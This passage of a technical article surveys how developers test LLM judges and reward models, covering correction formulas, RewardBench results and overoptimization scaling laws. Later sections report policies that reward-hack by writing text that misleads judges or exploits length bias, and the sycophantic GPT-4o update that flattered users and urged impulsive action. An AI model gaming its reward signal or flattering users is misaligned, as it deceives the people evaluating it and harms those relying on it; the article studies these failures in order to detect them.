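| Uncorrected grades | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing the error rates across models made a wrong result much worse. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a t − f of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. Because the formula divides by t − f, a small value magnifies any error in the rates. Prediction-powered inference, using labels for each model, identified the better model but overstated its lead.

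Fiedler recommends measuring t − f for each model before using the same error rates for all of them. A clear difference between models is a reason not to share error rates, but a small difference doesn't make sharing safe. On mathematics, the two models' t − f values were statistically indistinguishable and their accuracy was almost equal, yet correcting with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

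Judges that are too lenient often have a low t − f. NUS AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* reports that 14 models judging feedback on 366 faulty Python programs accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. That makes t − f about 0.21, so a 10-point difference in quality would appear as about 2 points in the judges' scores. Rejecting feedback when at least four of the 14 judges flagged it cut the largest error in the estimated scores to 2.8%. A regression that modeled each judge's error rates cut it to 1.2%, but needed about 200 hours of human labeling.

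### The constrained-likelihood method

When human labels are scarce, the estimates of t and f can be far off. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, address this by estimating h, t and f together and keeping t and f within a plausible range. Their method looks for the values that maximize the log-likelihood, which measures how well the values explain all the data:

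n₁₁ log(h t) + n₁₀ log(h (1 − t)) + n₀₁ log((1 − h) f) + n₀₀ log((1 − h)(1 − f)) + N₁ log(j) + N₀ log(1 − j)

The first four terms cover the human-labeled sample. In the example, people and the judge both chose A in n₁₁ = 76 comparisons, only people chose A in n₁₀ = 8, only the judge did in n₀₁ = 36, and neither did in n₀₀ = 80. In the remaining comparisons, the judge chose A in N₁ = 5,500 and B in N₀ = 4,500. The term j is the judge's win rate implied by h, t and f.

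Without limits on t and f, this method is about as precise in large samples as tuned prediction-powered inference. Shen and colleagues restrict each rate to a 75% credible interval calculated from the human labels, which in the example is about 0.86 to 0.93 for t and 0.26 to 0.36 for f. This restriction reduces the variance but can introduce bias, because a 75% interval misses the true rate fairly often. The method also assumes that both sets of data are random samples of the same model's answers.

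In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the limits reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true rate) by up to about 9%, roughly the same improvement as adding 10% more human labels. Estimating the rates separately for answers where the judge was more confident and answers where it was less confident reduced the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when there were few labels. Both tests involved estimating how often a model fails, so the gains may differ for preferences.

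### Why correction can at best halve the labels

The savings from a judge depend on the correlation, ρ, between its verdicts and the human ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased correction can make a random sample of human labels worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many, however many verdicts the judge adds. The result applies to yes-or-no scores. In the example, ρ² is about 0.35, so the 200 labels are worth at most about 307.

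Their main theorem concerns a judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. If the judge's agreement with the human labels is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own score, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. The judge can then at best halve the number of human labels needed.

To see why, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and a judge has 90% agreement. The judge makes 10 errors, as many as the model. The table shows three ways the judge can make those errors.

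| Wrong answers the judge catches | Right answers it rejects | What 100 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 100 |
| 5 of 10 | 5 of 90 | 125 |
| 10 of 10 | 10 of 90 | 180 |

All three judges have 90% agreement, but the one that accepts every answer saves the developer no human labels. The best judge rejects 20 answers, including every wrong one, but half of those rejections are mistakes. To find out how many rejections are mistaken, the developer needs more than half as many human labels as it would take to measure the model's errors directly.

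The limit matters most for new frontier models, for which there may be no better judge. It doesn't hold when the judge is clearly more accurate than the model it evaluates, either because that model is weak or because judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each label worth up to four labels. In tests of yes-or-no grading on MMLU, a label was worth more than two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, a label was worth close to two for some models but always less than two.

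The proof also assumes that the developer must learn the judge's error rates from the same human labels. Shen and colleagues show that if the rates were known exactly, more judge verdicts would keep improving the estimate. In practice, the rates would have to come from other models or prompts, an approach that failed in Fiedler's biology test.

The theorem usually doesn't cover two closely matched models either, because the judge's agreement is higher than the win rate, which is near 50%. The general formula still applies. If people split about evenly and the judge errs equally in both directions, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. At 85% agreement, each human label is worth up to 1.96 labels without the judge, but at the roughly 70% that GPT-4 reached on the closest MT-Bench pairs, it is worth only 1.19. Telling a 55% win rate from an even split takes about 400 human votes, and a judge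 with 70% agreement would reduce that to about 340. A better judge could save more, up to the human ceiling on agreement for those pairs.

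## Testing a reward model before training on it

A reward model influences every update of the policy, so a fault discovered late can already have affected much of the training. The usual test before training uses prompts with two answers, one clearly better than the other. The reward model scores each answer separately, and its accuracy is the percentage of prompts for which the better answer gets the higher score. Guessing would give 50%.

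### How RewardBench and RewardBench 2 build their pairs

Developers used to test reward models on votes held back from older preference datasets, where disagreement between annotators limited accuracy to about 60–70%. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) avoided this limit by using pairs in which one answer is better for a reason that people can check. It has 2,985 pairs in four sections.

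| Section | Typical better answer | Typical worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Written by a strong model, or rated 10 on MT-Bench | Written by a much weaker model, or rated 1 |
| Chat Hard | Follows the instruction | Looks polished but answers a slightly different instruction |
| Safety | Refuses a dangerous request | Complies with it |
| Reasoning | Correct code or mathematics | Contains a bug or a wrong step |

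The Safety section also includes harmless requests that contain alarming words, for which the better answer is the helpful one. ArmoRM, the best open model in the original study, was right on 96.9% of Chat pairs and 76.8% of Chat Hard pairs. The larger Prometheus 2 model was right on 47.1% of Chat Hard pairs, slightly below chance.

RewardBench's pairs mostly test whether a reward model notices mistakes. People usually prefer answers without mistakes, but many real votes are between two acceptable answers, and RewardBench provides little evidence about how a model would judge those.

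By 2025 the leading models were close to the top of the scale. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by giving each prompt one right answer and three wrong ones. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts came from real conversations that had not appeared in other benchmarks. In one prompt, the task is to classify a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The right answer is acute scalene, and all three wrong answers call it obtuse. In another, the task is to give the root meaning of "politics" with an emoji at the end of every sentence, and the wrong answers leave out some of the emojis.

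A separate set of questions has many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one. The score gap between right and wrong answers should also be larger than the spread among the right answers, so that training doesn't teach the policy to always answer "red".

Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench, partly because they had to rank the right answer above three wrong ones instead of one. A model that is right on 90% of pairs would do this only 0.9³ = 73% of the time if its errors were independent. The real figure would tend to be higher, because the three pairs share the same right answer and so the errors usually aren't independent.

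### A benchmark tested against human votes

A reward model's benchmark score is useful only if it predicts how well a policy trained on that model will perform. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They first built a two-part benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations.

The first part contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, cast by 6,120 people on answers from 20 strong models. The researchers calculated how often each reward model picked the same answer as the voter, excluding ties, and how well its ranking of the 20 models matched the voters' ranking.

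The second part has 2,555 prompts from mathematics, coding and other tasks where a program can check the answer. One model answered each prompt 32 times, so the reward model had to compare answers from the same model, as it would in training. The researchers left out most prompts that the model nearly always got right or wrong. On pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, the best reward model scored the correct answer higher 69% of the time.

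They then chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to train its own copy of Llama 3.1 8B, keeping everything else the same. For each copy, the reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The top answer to each prompt became the "chosen" one and was paired with a "rejected" answer drawn at random from the ranking. The researchers then trained the copy on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones.

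Finally, the nine trained models went on Chatbot Arena under anonymous names for six days, along with three untrained Llama models. Users cast 12,190 votes.

| Reward model used in training | Accuracy on checkable pairs | Arena score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 61% | 1189 |
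| None (original Llama 3.1 8B) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork 8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 61% | 1172 |

Each score has a margin of about 10 points. The best trained model would beat the original in about 55% of votes. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement, including the largest, which has 340 billion parameters.

Accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor of these scores. How well a reward model ranked the 20 models had almost no correlation with them. A reward model can rank systems well by giving higher scores to answers from the generally better ones, but this doesn't help it choose among 16 answers from one system.

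The benchmark's overall correlation with the outcome was 0.77. It rose to about 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories of prompt. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training, so a high average score offers limited protection.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome, so a developer who picked the highest-scoring of these nine models would have tended to get a worse policy. All nine came from near the top of the leaderboard, where small differences may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than quality, so the result doesn't mean that low scores are good. Malik and colleagues later found some support for this explanation when scores on the two versions of RewardBench matched less closely for other developers' models than for models they had trained themselves.

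The study is the best available check of reward-model tests against people, but it covers only nine models. A correlation of 0.77 from nine independent points has a 95% interval of about 0.22 to 0.95. The study also compared many combinations of metrics and categories, which somewhat inflates the best result. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, so the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps generating new ones.

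### Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues tested both uses of a reward model. For best-of-n sampling, they drew 16 answers to each prompt from one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, and used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring answer. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers on seven tasks, including mathematics and coding. The benchmark is therefore very useful to a developer who only needs to choose among finished answers.

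The reinforcement learning experiments trained the same policy with 17 reward models using PPO, a standard algorithm that updates the policy in small steps. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strong ones, built on the policy's own base and trained on similar prompts | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
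| Two built on the same base but trained on other prompts | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Three deliberately weak ones | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

Eight of the nine strong reward models scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on the benchmark, yet their policies performed within about a point of each other. The best policy came from the lowest-scoring of the eight, at 55.5. Once a reward model from the policy's own family was reasonably good, a higher benchmark score did not visibly improve the policy.

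The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored highest on the benchmark and in best-of-16 sampling, but they barely improved the policy in training. Their base model and Tulu both descend from the same original Llama model, so a reward model may work poorly in training even when its base model is fairly closely related to the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

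The correlation can change sign depending on which reward models are included. Across all 17, the published scores have a correlation of about 0.72 with the results after PPO. Without the three deliberately weak ones, it is about −0.72. The benchmark can identify a terrible reward model, but it is a poor way to choose among decent ones for reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to better results after training, although its largest reward model, at 72 billion parameters, did best.

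One reason for the difference is that best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. In reinforcement learning, the gaps between scores also matter, and each update changes the answers the reward model scores next. These outcomes are task scores, so they don't show which policy people would have preferred.

### Two reward models with the same ranking

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* explains how a policy can improve slowly even when its reward model is perfectly accurate. Suppose a policy writes an excellent, a fair and a poor answer to a prompt equally often, and almost never writes gibberish. Two reward models, X and Y, both have scores ranging from −1 to 1 and rank the four answers identically.

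| Answer | Share of the policy's answers | Score from X | Score from Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1/3 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Fair | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Poor | 1/3 | 0.0 | 0.90 |
| Gibberish | Almost 0 | −1.0 | −1.00 |

X and Y have the same accuracy, and both would pick the excellent answer in best-of-n sampling. In a simplified policy with one adjustable number (a logit) for each answer, a training step changes that number by

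step size × share of answers × (score − average score)

With a step size of 1, this is 1/3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.167 under X and 1/3 × 0.05 ≈ 0.017 under Y for the excellent answer. After one step, the policy writes the excellent answer 39.0% of the time under X and 33.9% under Y. Training under Y takes about ten steps to match one step under X.

The paper measures this separation by the variance of the scores across the policy's own answers. It is 0.167 for X and 0.00167 for Y, a hundred times smaller. Y separates answers well only where the policy rarely goes. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the true quality by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

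variance^(−1/3)

A variance 100 times smaller therefore makes the guaranteed minimum training time about 4.6 times longer. The actual slowdown can be larger, as it is here. Some training algorithms rescale the scores for each prompt. This would remove the difference between X and Y in this example but could magnify noise in nearly equal scores.

The paper's experiments used another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human preferences. One reward model tested gave ArmoRM's scores compressed into a narrower range. Because the order was unchanged, it was perfectly accurate, but its variance was only 0.111. Training a small language model on it raised the ArmoRM score much more slowly than training on reward models with variances of 0.31 to 0.63, even though those ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain after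 one pass through the data better than either measure alone, with a correlation of 0.94, though this was based on only a handful of reward models.

Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the answers. A reward model trained without the policy's answers was right on 76.2% of pairs from a standard dataset, but on only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy. The paper found that reward models with this pattern worked poorly for training policies. A developer should therefore sample answers from the policy before training, have people label some pairs, and check the reward model's accuracy and the spread of its scores on those answers.

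*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that some wrong scores speed up learning. Suppose the policy writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a fair one 60% and a poor one 39%, with true scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. The average score is 0.31. By the formula above, the first step raises the fair answer's logit by 0.6 × 0.19 = 0.114 and the excellent one's by only 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.007, so the policy drifts toward fair answers and may stay there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the fair answer a 0, the average falls to 0.01. The first step then lowers the fair answer's logit and still raises the excellent one's slightly.

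An accuracy test would count that wrong score against the reward model, along with any errors on answers the policy almost never writes. Shang and colleagues show that errors on such rare answers are nearly harmless at first. They developed versions of accuracy that weight each error by the harm it does in training. These usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

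### Reward models that write a judgment first

A generative reward model, much like an LLM judge, writes an assessment of the answers before it gives a verdict. A developer can turn the verdict into a reward by having the model compare each answer from the policy with a reference answer, then giving +1 for a win and −1 for anything else. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that conventional reward models did better at 7 or 8 billion parameters, but that generative ones improved much more with size.

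Developers can also test the written assessment that a generative reward model produces with its verdict. In *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a user says that their presentation went terribly and they froze. Answer A is comforting and gives practical advice as a list, while answer B lectures about the amygdala. A generative reward model correctly prefers A, but its written reason is that the bullet points make A easier to scan. A policy trained on such verdicts might learn to write lists instead of showing empathy.

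Lai and colleagues trained the same policy with each of two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even though its reward kept rising.

RRM-32B gave correct verdicts with sound reasons less often than Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences with written comments. RRM-32B's verdicts were correct 74.7% of the time, but 59% of those correct verdicts had reasons that didn't match the reference explanation. Its verdict and reasons were both right in 30.6% of cases (0.747 × 0.41), compared with 44.5% for Qwen3-14B.

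The researchers then calculated how well each measure predicted the average benchmark results of the trained policies.

| Measure | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 0.366 | 0.382 | 0.220 |
| Right verdict and right reason | 0.947 | 0.924 | 0.963 |

The contrast depends heavily on one model, RRM-32B. The published figures match a comparison of seven reward models, and recalculating the HelpSteer3 correlations without RRM-32B gives about 0.81 for verdicts alone and 0.90 for verdicts with reasons. Accuracy was therefore a fair guide to the other six, but it did not reveal the problem with RRM-32B, which ruined the policy trained on it and is the kind of model a developer most needs to detect before training.

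The HelpSteer3 result is also the most convincing of the three because its reference explanations combine comments from people. For the other two datasets, Gemini 3 Pro was given the winning answer and wrote a justification for it, which may not be the reason people preferred that answer. Gemini also judged whether the reasons matched the reference explanations. Its judgments agreed well with those of human annotators (an F1 score of 0.90), but this was measured on only 53 examples. Whether human voters would prefer the resulting policies remains untested.

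Training a reward model on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse. For Qwen3-14B, this raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with the wrong reason rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. When Lai and colleagues rewarded only correct verdicts with matching reasons, that share fell to 29.2%. The policy trained with this reward model averaged 61.7 across eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for the policy trained with the verdict-only model.

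### Rubric rewards

A rubric reward replaces the overall verdict with a list of criteria for each prompt. A language model, called the verifier, decides whether the answer meets each one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward as

reward = (weights of good criteria met + weights of bad criteria avoided) / total weight

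Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn. The rubric gives 5 points for advising cool running water, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor, and 4 for not recommending butter. An answer that recommends cool running water but mentions neither doctors nor butter gets (5 + 0 + 4) / 12 = 0.75.

A developer can test the verifier one criterion at a time before training. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several verifiers with the majority vote of three leading models on answers to 1,000 science prompts.

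| Verifier | Agreement | Criteria wrongly credited | Criteria wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.5% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

All three were too lenient, which is a particular concern in training because a policy can earn reward by writing answers that only seem to meet the criteria. The three leading models are not a perfect standard either, since their agreement with medical and science graders was a macro-F1 of about 80 out of 100.

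The wording of a rubric can make answers easier to verify. About a third of the wrongly credited criteria that the researchers analyzed had two requirements, only one of which the answer met. If a criterion asks for a drug and its dose, a developer can split it into two. But no verifier can make up for a missing criterion. If the burn rubric doesn't mention brevity, a ten-page answer can still get full marks.

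### Testing for one person's preferences

All these tests assume that the same answer is better for everyone. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which the better answer depends on the user. For each question, a model wrote one answer that met the user's personal criteria and another that, by design, ignored them. Annotators rated both kinds highly for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but on the personal criteria the first kind averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

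The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored no higher than 75.9% in any of the three subject areas. But in the main test, the reward models saw neither the user's history nor the criteria. They could do better than chance only because personal criteria overlap with what most people like, so the test is weak evidence of how well they can use personal information.

Ma and colleagues also compared the benchmark's ranking of six reward models with how well the models performed in use. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for PPO. These correlations were higher than those for two earlier personalized benchmarks, and the researchers conclude that their benchmark predicts results faithfully. But six models in random order would reach 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The researchers point out that the many pairs give each model's accuracy a narrow margin of error, but the correlation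 is still based on only six models. The policy also had only half a billion parameters, and an LLM judge graded its answers.

Adding the user's past questions directly to the prompt made the reward models less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above its original level, when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of the user's likely criteria. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the reward models were given the true criteria, so the main difficulty was working out what the user wanted.

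## Checking the score while a model is trained to raise it

A reward model can do well on every test before it is used in training and still give misleading scores once training starts. The tests mostly use ordinary answers, while training favors the highest-scoring ones, including any that the reward model overrates.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is nonsense that the reward model scores above everything else. A validation set of 500 pairs would contain about one such answer, which would lower the reward model's accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. But best-of-16 sampling would pick nonsense for 1.6% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 for 63%. Reinforcement learning can also make an overrated kind of answer common even if the starting model almost never wrote it, and the validation set may contain no examples of it.

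### How far training has moved the policy

Researchers usually plot overoptimization against the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence, which measures how much the trained policy's answers differ from the starting policy's:

KL = sum over all answers y of π(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained policy writes answer y, π₀(y) is the starting policy's probability, and the logarithm is natural. Suppose the starting policy writes each of two answers half the time, and the trained policy writes the first 90% of the time. Then

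KL = 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37

An unchanged policy has a KL of 0. Best-of-n sampling also changes which answers users see, and its KL depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

### A reward model in place of people

Tracing overoptimization with human votes would take a huge number of votes, because the differences are small and each point on the curve needs its own. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of the policy's answers by choosing the one it scored higher in each pair. The researchers then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, and tracked the policy's gold score.

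At first both scores rose. With more optimization, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score well, where R is the gain over the starting policy and d is the square root of KL:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α measures how much optimization helps at first, and β measures how quickly overoptimization cancels that benefit. Their values depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data. The table uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling.

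| Answers per prompt (n) | KL | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gain peaks at d = α / 2β, which is 2 here. Choosing the best of 16 answers achieves 90% of the peak gain, and choosing the best of 60,000 achieves less than that. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment at 60,000. The formula predicted the result well, which is much better evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

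For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it reaches a maximum of 1.36 when KL is about 7.4 and returns to zero when KL is about 55. Beyond that, the policy is worse than before training. These KL values are not comparable with those for best-of-n sampling, since reinforcement learning used far more KL for a similar gain.

Larger proxies had a lower β, so gold scores declined more slowly. More labels helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller policy's.

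Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to prevent overoptimization. In this experiment, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but didn't raise the gold score at any given KL. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### What random errors alone would do

Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus random noise, both normally distributed and independent of each other. The answers with the highest proxy scores will tend to be good ones that also had lucky noise. On average,

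true gain = r² × proxy gain

where r is the correlation between the proxy score and true quality. This follows from the line that best predicts quality from the proxy score. Its slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the proxy. The noise is independent of quality, so the covariance is just the variance of quality, and the slope is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise) = r²

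If quality and noise have equal variance, the squared correlation (r²) between the proxy score and quality is 0.5, and a 2-point rise in the proxy score corresponds to a 1-point rise in quality. Prometheus 2's correlation of 0.555 with human scores on FLASK would mean that 31% of a gain in the proxy score is a gain in quality. The first Prometheus's correlation of 0.897 on 45 selected answers would put that share at 80%.

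Both percentages are probably too high for training, because the correlations were calculated across answers to different questions. Training improves a policy by selecting among answers to the same question, where GPT-5's correlation in Landesberg's experiment was only 0.27. Under the same assumptions, best-of-n sampling achieves a fraction of the gain from perfect selection equal to the correlation r. The predicted fraction for GPT-5 is therefore 27%, close to the 21% Landesberg observed. GPT-5's many tied scores may explain some of the difference.

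In this model, more optimization always brings some true gain, even if the developer overestimates how much, so the falling gold scores must have another cause.

### Why the true score can fall

Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. Suppose all the answers in the training data have 100 to 300 words and the longer ones are better. A reward model might learn to add a point for every 100 words. Its scores would be right for every answer in that range, but it would give a rambling 900-word answer a 9 when people would give it a 2. In other experiments, the researchers had seen optimized policies write very long answers even when short ones would have been better.

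*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an LLM judge's score as the sum of three terms:

judge's score = true reward + bias + noise

A policy can't learn to exploit noise in the score, because the noise varies unpredictably from one answer to the next. But a bias toward long or self-praising answers applies to many prompts, so the policy can learn to write that way in general. If writing this way makes the answers worse, the true reward falls while the score rises.

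Training pushes a model toward answers that the proxy scores highly, so the proxy's errors on the best answers matter most. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the result of training depends on the proxy's accuracy on high-quality answers rather than on its average error. To check that accuracy, a developer can draw many answers to each prompt, keep those with the highest proxy scores, and ask people to compare them.

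### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms such as DPO train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so there is no reward score to watch. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that these algorithms overoptimize too. The researchers trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC. For each method, they tried seven settings that controlled how far the policy could move from its starting point. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with reference summaries from the dataset.

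As KL increased, the win rate rose and then fell. When training allowed a larger KL, the policy often did best after training on only a quarter of the data. IPO was less prone to this decline, and the largest IPO model showed little or none. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization, which suggests that the policies were also exploiting other features.

The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fit these win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fit them about as well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact formula. The win rates are based on GPT-4's verdicts instead of human votes, which might peak at a different point.

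A developer can't find the peak from the training statistics either. For DPO and SLiC, the training loss and the policy's accuracy on preference pairs had little relation to its win rate. For IPO they were weakly related to win rate, but only because larger models did better on both.

### How much optimization the labels can support

The 2022 study didn't find a clean formula for how the amount of data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the highest achievable gain grows with

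√(log M)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Their theory treats the quality of each answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of 2M draws is typically no more than √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. Optimizing harder can't help a policy find a better answer than the comparisons could identify.

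They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain for the smallest proxy. The fit was nearly as good when they added noise that reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) and log M fitted too similarly to tell apart, but both fitted much better than growth in proportion to M or √M.

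Extra labels therefore add little. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing the number of comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 would raise the gain by about 11%. The theory also implies that the KL budget, which is how far the developer lets the policy move, should grow only with the logarithm of M. Under the theory's upper and lower bounds, ten times as many comparisons would allow the budget to grow by about 1.2 to 2.3 units of KL.

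These results help a developer plan, but they don't show when to stop a particular run. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the gold score, which a developer doesn't have. They also simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting existing answers, and left tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

### When the gold standard is also fooled

A gold model differs from people in ways that matter for all these curves. It scores a given response the same way every time, and it may make the same mistakes as proxies of a similar design. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it also leaves out the difference between what labelers choose and what they want. They expected their curves to break down once policies could manipulate the proxy.

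In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed this with fairly small policies. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge before training | Gold score of the policies |
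|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 0.878 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, immediate score with rubrics | 0.897 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasons first | 0.859 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasons first | 0.893 | Kept rising |

Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, did not predict which judges would work. The judge with the highest agreement led to overoptimization, while the one with the lowest seemed to work well. A KL penalty did not prevent the decline with the immediate-score judges.

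But the rising gold scores were misleading too. When the researchers read 100 answers from one of the policies, they found it had learned to write text that misled judges instead of doing what users asked. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to rule this out did not help. The policy, built on Llama 3.1 8B, also misled a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compared answers instead of scoring them. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in about 90% of creative writing comparisons on a newer version of Arena-Hard.

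The gold scores did contain a hint, because they rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. A sudden jump in every automatic score is a good reason for a person to read the answers before training continues.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

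According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the post includes no experiment that separates their effects.

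| Check before launch | What OpenAI saw |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behavior | Generally good results |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that its behavior was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the launch process |

OpenAI had to choose between the good numbers and the testers' impressions, and it launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

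Unlike in the experiments with gold models, much of the misleading evidence came from people. Users who press thumbs-up are reacting to one answer and may not yet know whether the advice was good. In its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Asking more people which answer they liked might have produced the same result, so human comparisons can't replace tests for specific harmful behavior.

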